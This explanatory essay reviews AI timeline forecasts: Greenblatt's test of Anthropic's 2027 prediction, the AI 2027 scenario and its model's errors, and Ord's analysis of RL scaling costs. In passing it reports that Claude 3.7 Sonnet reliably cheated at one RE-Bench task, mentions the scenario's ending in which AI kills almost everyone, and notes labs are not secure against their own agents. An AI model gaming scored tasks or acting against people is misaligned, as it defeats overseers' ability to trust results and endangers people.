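Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried in late 2025 to turn Anthropic's prediction into something that events could prove wrong. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Carry out AI research and development with essentially no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would.
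- Do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any given company in most relevant fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these at the start of July 2027. Anthropic had never given a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%.

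He also wanted earlier signs. Amodei had offered one in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and possibly "essentially all" of it within twelve. Greenblatt believed that the 90% prediction had not come true on time. By January 2026, according to Axios, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products, four to seven months later than Amodei had predicted.

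Greenblatt thought this was a poor measure anyway. Anthropic employees had estimated that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they kept.

Anthropic had published no other intermediate predictions, so he built a schedule by compressing the one in *AI 2027*. He judged that the scenario reaches powerful AI in September 2027, and that the real world in October 2025 was where the scenario had been in June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario's progress to fit into about 17 months, so he shortened every interval to roughly 60% of its length. By "research engineers" he means the people who write and run the software for AI experiments.

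| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | | Does essentially all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Does essentially all AI research and development |
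| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

He gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, mainly because the schedule required much faster progress than the trend. It starts with AI completing tasks of about 1.5 hours inside an AI company and reaches 80 hours, or two working weeks, by June 2026. Task length would have to double nearly six times in eight months, or once every six weeks. METR's long-run trend was one doubling every seven months.

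Greenblatt considered several reasons progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that even making engineers ten times faster would make AI progress only about 70% faster, since research also depends on other inputs. A breakthrough could also speed up progress, but he thought breakthroughs big enough to beat the trend came about once a decade.

He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. In 18 months, AI had gone from almost useless as an independent programmer to fairly good, and another 18 months of similar progress might take it most of the way. But he thought powerful AI might come one to four years after AI could do all the engineering.

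Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected but slower than the schedule. From the METR trend, he expected models to reach a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of the year. METR was already warning in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that, which suggests that the best models were at or near 16 hours by then. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate performance on real work inside a company, so 16 hours corresponds to an eight-hour working day. The schedule set that milestone for March 2026, so models reached it about two months late but some seven months earlier than he had expected.

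The later milestones look much worse for Anthropic. Two-week tasks correspond to a METR horizon of 160 hours. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year from 16 hours in May 2026, they would be around 60 hours by December, or about four days of real company work, and would not reach 160 until May 2027. The schedule had AI completing tasks of many months by September. The gap is large, although this extrapolates beyond what METR can measure and companies have stronger unreleased models.

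By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, but this was still well short of the full automation of research engineering that the schedule required by then.

The July 2027 deadline has not passed, so the prediction could still come true. Greenblatt had written in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would move his own forecasts earlier and Anthropic should probably move its forecasts later.

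## The AI 2027 scenario

Greenblatt took his schedule from *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and colleagues. In it, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The website had almost a million visitors within a few weeks.

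The scenario depends on reinforcement learning continuing to work as tasks get longer. AI 2027 is accompanied by a statistical model that explains why its authors found 2027 plausible. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, and its dates depend heavily on whether that trend speeds up.

### What happens in the story

In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet. Few people use them, because they are unreliable and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents do better and begin to change how programmers work. Late in the year, OpenBrain builds Agent-1 with 200 times the computation used for GPT-4 and concentrates on making it good at AI research.

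By the end of 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast. In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 continuously. It pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, runs RL on a growing collection of hard problems, and trains each day's version on data from the previous day's version. In March 2027, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and research runs about four times as fast as it would without AI. OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running. By September, a successor is better than any human at AI research.

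The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes time to build systems that people can oversee. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors chose what they thought most likely for the main points, such as the timing and the government's involvement, but had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely.

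Three of the scenario's premises extend what reasoning models had already shown. The first is that RL, which had worked on problems that take a person minutes or hours, would also work on projects that take weeks or months. The second is that models would produce good training data for their successors, the process Gwern described after o3. The third is that automated coding would speed up the rest of AI research, which 80,000 Hours later questioned. Each premise was defensible in April 2025, but the scenario depends on all three holding in sequence with hardly any delay, so even a reader who found each one likely could reasonably expect a later date.

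### Time horizon extension

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student and part-time intern at METR, set out two versions of the model in *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Both forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computation to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

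The simpler version, "time horizon extension", starts from the 80% time horizon of the best public model in March 2025 and estimates when that horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Ranges in the table are 80% intervals, and a work year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
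| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

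Lifland thought that AI able to do six months of real work would be enough, but he set the required time horizon at ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were slower than a company's own engineers. Jurkovic argued for a shorter one. METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so AI might surpass people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached years.

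The simulation draws a value for each input from its range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. In the runs where doublings get faster, which forecasters call superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect it. The first was that the METR trend had been faster since 2024. The second was that they thought a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one, whereas going from a one-day project to a two-day one takes more. They admitted that the second reason might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

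### One extrapolation by hand

With Lifland's median inputs, the horizon has to grow from a quarter of an hour to 20,000 hours. That is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which comes to 37 months for 16.3 doublings. The table repeats the calculation with METR's two measured doubling times, counting from mid-March 2025.

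| Initial doubling time | Doublings stay the same | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (trend since 2024) | December 2029 | August 2027 |
| 4.5 months (the model's median) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | September 2034 | December 2029 |

With the same starting point and target, the forecast dates can differ by seven years, depending on the initial doubling time and whether later doublings get shorter. If every doubling takes the same time, cutting that time from seven months to 3.5 brings the date forward by almost five years. At the model's median doubling time, assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last brings the date forward by three years.

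The assumption also makes the choice of target matter much less. Jurkovic's target is about 240 hours, less than an eightieth of Lifland's. If every doubling takes the same time, Lifland's target takes 29 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's, but if each doubling is shorter than the last, it takes only eight months longer. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ falls towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in December 2028.

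These dates leave out the help that AI gives to AI research. In Lifland's median case, AI made software research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. The original code raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. At a fraction *x* of the way to the target, it was

*m*(*x*) = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ

In the model, half of AI progress comes from better software and half from more computation. AI speeds up only the software half, so when it multiplies the pace of software progress by *m*, it multiplies the overall pace by (*m* + 1)/2. Over the whole path, this cuts the time needed to about 52% of what it would be without the speedup.

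Adding four months for speed and cost, applying that cut, and subtracting the 1.2-month internal lead gives June 2028 if the doubling time stays constant and November 2026 if it shrinks. With Lifland's inputs, the simulation's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second version, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one because luck affected its scores too much and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

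The first step was to forecast when AI would reach a score of 1.5, which the forecasters estimated to be about what the best human could score. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores gave a date in 2026. They then used their judgment to adjust that date, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to the start of 2031.

An AI with that score would still fall short of a superhuman coder in several ways. The forecasters estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate it would take to overcome each shortcoming. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates.

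| Gap (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
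| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation adds the gaps, shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, and subtracts the time by which companies' internal models are ahead of public ones. It also assumes that computing power grows more slowly from 2029, when companies may struggle to keep increasing their spending. The sums of medians in the table are only a rough guide to the result.

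| Median for the superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch forecast a superhuman coder four years later than Lifland did in the same model, though it expected task length to be less of an obstacle. They disagreed almost entirely about the next stage, when the AI has to work in large codebases without feedback from a scorer. In METR's study, AI agents had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. FutureSearch saw this as a sign of how much the agents relied on feedback that real projects don't provide. It was also unclear how well reasoning models in general would work without such feedback.

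FutureSearch added another year for events outside the model. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists government intervention, a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, stumbles by the leading companies, and the chance that those companies would not make automated coding their top priority. So one of the three sets of forecasts published with *AI 2027* put the scenario's central event six years later than the scenario does. FutureSearch's 80% interval still began in 2027.

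### The authors' own dates

The authors began drafting in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published. In the discussion under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of them explained that it had been too late to delay the whole story by a year. In the scenario's first footnote, the authors wrote that it depicted "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later.

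| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in February 2025, two months after o3 was announced, while company leaders were sounding more confident. His main reason, quoted in a record the AI Futures Project later compiled, was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, though he suspected that the pretraining slowdown had made him readier to accept it. He had less reason than most people to be surprised by o1 and o3, because in a scenario he wrote in August 2021 he had predicted that models would write out their reasoning and that developers would get better answers by using more computation on each question. His own large change came in 2020, when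 his median moved from about 2050 early in the year to 2030 in November.

The same modeling helped move Lifland in the opposite direction, first to 2032 and then, once the model was finished, to 2031. He kept his coder median at 2030, later than either version's result, because the model might be wrong or incomplete and most of the other considerations he knew of pointed to later dates. With medians in 2027 and 2028, the model would have looked slow to Kokotajlo and fast to Lifland, and it narrowed the difference between them from eight years to three.

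Neither man's forecast history shows reasoning models simply moving timelines earlier. Lifland also can't fully explain some of his changes. He attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, rejected most of the criticisms but acknowledged several errors, one of which had a large effect on the forecast dates.

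That error was in the multiplier for AI's help with research. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it put research speed in 2022 at about 0.6 times the speed without AI, which makes no sense for a period when AI helped a little or not at all. Lifland had intended only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow by a constant percentage. With the intended formula, AI makes research 1.87 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder, compared with 3.06 times in the published code. In the hand calculation above, AI's help then cuts the time needed to 65% instead of 52%, and the constant-doubling date moves from June 2028 to April 2029. The AI Futures Project found that the fix delayed the full simulation's median by about nine months.

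The group had already corrected other problems in May 2025, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The most important was that the original model didn't account enough for diminishing returns to research. Those changes moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. With all the fixes, the time-horizon median became November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

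A delay of 27 months is large compared with most of the changes that people attributed to reasoning models. It also helps explain why Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He cited the corrections to the model, which were unrelated to what AI could do, and a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down.

titotal's main target was the superexponential assumption. At the median inputs the curve becomes infinite within four years even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond, and a Reddit user who tried 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The AI Futures Project answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, a model with a tiny horizon is further back on the curve and should have a longer doubling time. That is a good answer to the nanosecond example. It doesn't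 explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter.

The group relied on general arguments for superexponential growth. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Long projects also depend on common skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so improvement in those skills should carry over between projects. By December 2025, Lifland thought he should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

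These arguments support some acceleration eventually but give little evidence of when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating the relative difficulty of different doublings without checking what his answers implied. They implied acceleration of about 7% per doubling from hours to weeks and 30% from weeks to years. Using 7% throughout would move the April 2028 date in the table of hand calculations to December 2028. Because changing an intuitive estimate by three percentage points moves the forecast by eight months, the forecast shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

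titotal also showed how little the data could settle. He fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. The group agreed with this part and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

The group also conceded problems with its presentation. The write-up hadn't made clear that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores only informed the forecasters' estimates and was not used in the simulation. A graph of time horizons on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the model, and the group later found that a coding error had made its curve rise too steeply during 2025. Soon after publication, METR's results for OpenAI's newest models fell near that curve. Alexander welcomed them as support for the prediction, while Kokotajlo said they were consistent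 with it but that it was "way too early to call". The group now considers them minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling rather than whether the doubling time was shrinking.

Finally, titotal and Lifland disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid making some kind of forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school relies on a guess about how long legal careers will last, even if they never write down a probability. He is right, but that is a better reason to make a rough estimate than to build a model with 14 or more uncertain inputs. The group replaced the model in December 2025, so its lasting value is mainly that outsiders could find its mistakes.

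### How the predictions have held up

The scenario is specific enough to check against events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from around the start of October 2025, put progress roughly one month behind the scenario, and the authors' own grading was harsher.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The group averaged the scores within categories and then combined the categories, which gave an overall pace between 58% and 66% of the scenario's, depending on the method. It summarized this as roughly 65%.

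The result depends considerably on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because it cared more about what AI could do than about the size of data centers, and that priority seems right.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
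|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph, the curve most readers saw. The group reported both figures.

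Most of the qualitative predictions were largely accurate. Personal-assistant agents appeared but had trouble gaining users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of these predictions were easy to make, and the group acknowledged that part of what the story predicted about how companies train their models was already true when it was published.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its year-long transition from automated coding to superintelligence would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computation and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for that it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

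The score rose during 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the grading that put the pace nearer 75%, and in August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the August version dropped older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had fared badly. If the pace stayed at 75%, the Automated Coder, the slightly weaker milestone the group now uses, would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

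In its August update, the group judged the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The chapter on the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computation a priority, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. OpenBrain also has enough security in the story to withstand criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, since neither was secure against its own AI agents. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

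A more serious objection is that the average gives uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, the same weight as other categories. In the February grading, uplift had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. The scenario's 2027 events happen only if uplift becomes large, but revenue and data centers can grow on schedule without AI doing any research. The average can therefore stay close to the predicted pace while the most important prediction is failing.

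The AI Futures Project replied that the low score mostly reflects a bad starting estimate. The authors wrote the story before METR published its trial of coding tools, and they assumed too much uplift at the outset. By late 2025, they thought uplift had reached about the level they had assumed for early 2025. On this account, uplift was growing at about the expected rate from a lower starting point.

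If so, uplift is most of a year behind the scenario, which is much less damaging than a pace of 17% would be. The reply is plausible but hard to check, because nobody measures uplift directly. The group's figures combine surveys, small trials and judgment, and the group revised the starting value after the fact.

Time horizons, the best-measured part of the forecast, are also becoming harder to check. In a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the story's pace, the 80% horizon is about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

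## Toby Ord's argument that reasoning gains would slow

The simpler version of the *AI 2027* model allowed about four months for companies to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough to use. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought cost was a much bigger obstacle. In four essays from September to December 2025, he argued that reasoning models had improved mainly by using far more computation, and that companies could not keep increasing it at the same rate. 80,000 Hours relied heavily on these essays when it explained why timelines had lengthened in 2025.

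### Longer thinking or better training

To separate the effect of RL from that of longer thinking, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He published the results in October 2025 in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

Ord plotted each model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths of thinking formed a nearly straight line. Extending that line back to the length of the older model's answers gives the score the new model would get at that length. The older model scored slightly below that point, and Ord credited the gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

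| Benchmark | Gain from RL (percentage points) | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (imitation AIME problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer thinking took up to 30 times as many tokens, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much.

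Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same data in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and credited about half the gain to RL and half to thinking. They estimated the effect of RL by turning the new model's thinking off. With thinking off, the new model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so part of the gain they credited to RL came from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

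His result comes from only one pair of models. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, his method would count that improvement as a gain from RL, so the true share from longer thinking would be higher. The split is also better evidence of who pays for the gains than of what caused them. As Ord acknowledged, RL taught the model to make good use of long chains of thought, so longer thinking would have helped little without it.

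### How much RL learns from each attempt

Ord had already argued in September that RL is an inefficient way to learn. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which Oxford Martin AIGI republished in October, compares how many bits of information a model receives from each kind of training. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

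Pretraining gives the model the correct next token at every step. With 100,000 possible tokens, each one provides at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model's predictions account for how common each token is. Ord estimated that only about 3 bits per token remain late in pretraining, when the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token.

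In RL, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it learns one thing, whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the information in that result is at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, and less when the result is easier to predict. *Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that success rates are very low for most of training. At a success rate of 1%, a right answer carries 6.64 bits but occurs once in 100 attempts, while a wrong answer carries only 0.0145 bits. The average is

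0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

Ord needed the length of a typical attempt to calculate the information per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that its R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so he took 10,000 as a round figure for early reasoning models. For longer tasks, he looked at METR's tests of o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including the text the model read. He guessed that o3 needed to write about a million tokens. The table extends his calculation to a 1% success rate.

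| Training | Bits per token | Compared with late pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 3 | 1 |
| RL, 10,000 tokens, 50% success | 0.0001 | 1/30,000 |
| RL, 10,000 tokens, 1% success | 0.000008 | 1/370,000 |
| RL, 1 million tokens, 50% success | 0.000001 | 1/3,000,000 |
| RL, 1 million tokens, 1% success | 0.00000008 | 1/37,000,000 |

Ord's estimate of "a millionth" is a rounded version of the fourth row. He warned that it compares the most a model could learn from each method, which may be very different from what it does learn. He added that developers might get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit, and that much of what a model learns in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

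*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord, takes that last point further. RL can produce large gains within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within ten. Training a model to predict every token in its own successful attempts supplies far more information than RL, but works less well in practice. The researcher argues that this is because most tokens in an attempt have little to do with whether it succeeds, while the few bits RL supplies are all relevant. This is a good reason not to treat the one-millionth figure as a measure of how well RL works.

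A fixed disadvantage also can't explain diminishing returns. If RL always needed a million times as much computation, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. But longer attempts could make the curve shallower. If each attempt's length grows in proportion to the number already made, 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many attempts.

Ord himself used the calculation mainly to argue that progress would become narrower. Pretraining teaches a model thousands of skills its developers never thought about, whereas RL mostly teaches the skills they choose. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

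### The cost of more RL

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, gives the evidence for diminishing returns. He went back to OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME scores, each covering a 100-fold range of computation. Over that range, longer thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking therefore takes about 10,000 times as much RL.

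Ord checked this rule against later models. o3 had ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, close to the predicted factor of √10, or 3.2. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but this doesn't test the rule because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used. The rule would imply about ten times as much as for o3.

RL had still been an efficient use of computation, because companies started with so little of it. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in RL adds to the total computation for training a model. By Ord's rule, each of these increases improves the model by the same amount.

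| RL computation as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training computation |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09x |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8x |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2x |

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already reached 100%. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

Ord also estimated how much RL it would take to match a full GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times as much thinking gives a similar gain, and he squared that to get a millionfold increase in RL. This calculation is separate from the one-millionth figure above. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centers of 200,000 chips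 each, and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

Ord concluded in October that RL might deliver one more jump beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive. His revised November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objected that the 10,000-fold estimate was based on limited data, because the original o1 charts had only a few points and no numbers on the computation axis. Ord's November version had already addressed the missing numbers by including a copy of the charts that had them.

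Epoch AI's more serious objection was that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, and that better methods could make the line steeper. In one much smaller-scale study, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold, and RL would then scale as well as longer thinking. His estimate therefore depends heavily on improvements that companies rarely publish.

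### The hourly cost of agents

METR tries to measure the longest tasks a model can complete, whatever the cost. Ord wanted to know whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. If an agent can do tasks three times as long for three times the price, it is as good value as before. If the price goes up tenfold instead, the agent is worse value, but the METR trend doesn't show this because it tracks only the length of the tasks.

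In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. He took his figures from a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grew with its budget. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

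Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from spending that companies couldn't sustain. He cautioned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, attributes most of the upward trend to those two OpenAI models. It also identifies a problem with the method, which is that METR's chart applies one maximum budget to every task. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget must be large enough to cover those too. For GPT-5, Ord was in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of only $1.29.

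The post used METR's token counts for individual attempts and found that recent models completed tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, a share that had not risen as models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

These figures probably make agents look somewhat cheaper than they are, because they come from successful attempts and models tend to succeed at cheaper tasks. But if failures cost as much as successes, a 50% success rate would only raise the 3% figure to 6%. A company would also have to pay someone to find the failures, a cost that METR's automatically scored tasks leave out. Still, this evidence is better than Ord's because it uses individual attempts instead of a budget curve.

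Ryan Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction that February in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent that uses eight times as much computation on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task is equally efficient on both. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

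METR has since proposed its own measure of cost-effectiveness, the "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, early results on a contest to train a small language model quickly were underwhelming, though newer models could do better. Agents may therefore be much more cost-effective on well-defined programming tasks than on AI research.

### From rising costs to later dates

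Ord's essays imply later dates for AGI because growth in computation would eventually depend on how fast companies could get more chips. He doesn't forecast a date in them.

o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much computation for RL. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* calculated that if tenfold increases continued every few months, RL could use as much computation as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

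DeepSeek's R1 used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for RL, and the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold in a year. Compute for the largest runs grows fourfold in that time, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year and closes in about 11 months.

From then on, a tenfold increase in RL would take about 20 months instead of four. By Ord's rule, repeating the improvement from o1 to o3 would take five times as long, unless methods improved. Epoch AI thought methods might improve, since better data and algorithms could account for much of the progress so far. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems even sooner.

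The supply of chips limits thinking time. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in an episode recorded on January 29, 2026 that companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question, but that the world doesn't have enough chips for ten or 100 minutes in ordinary use. If so, the gains of 2024 and 2025 would be a one-off.

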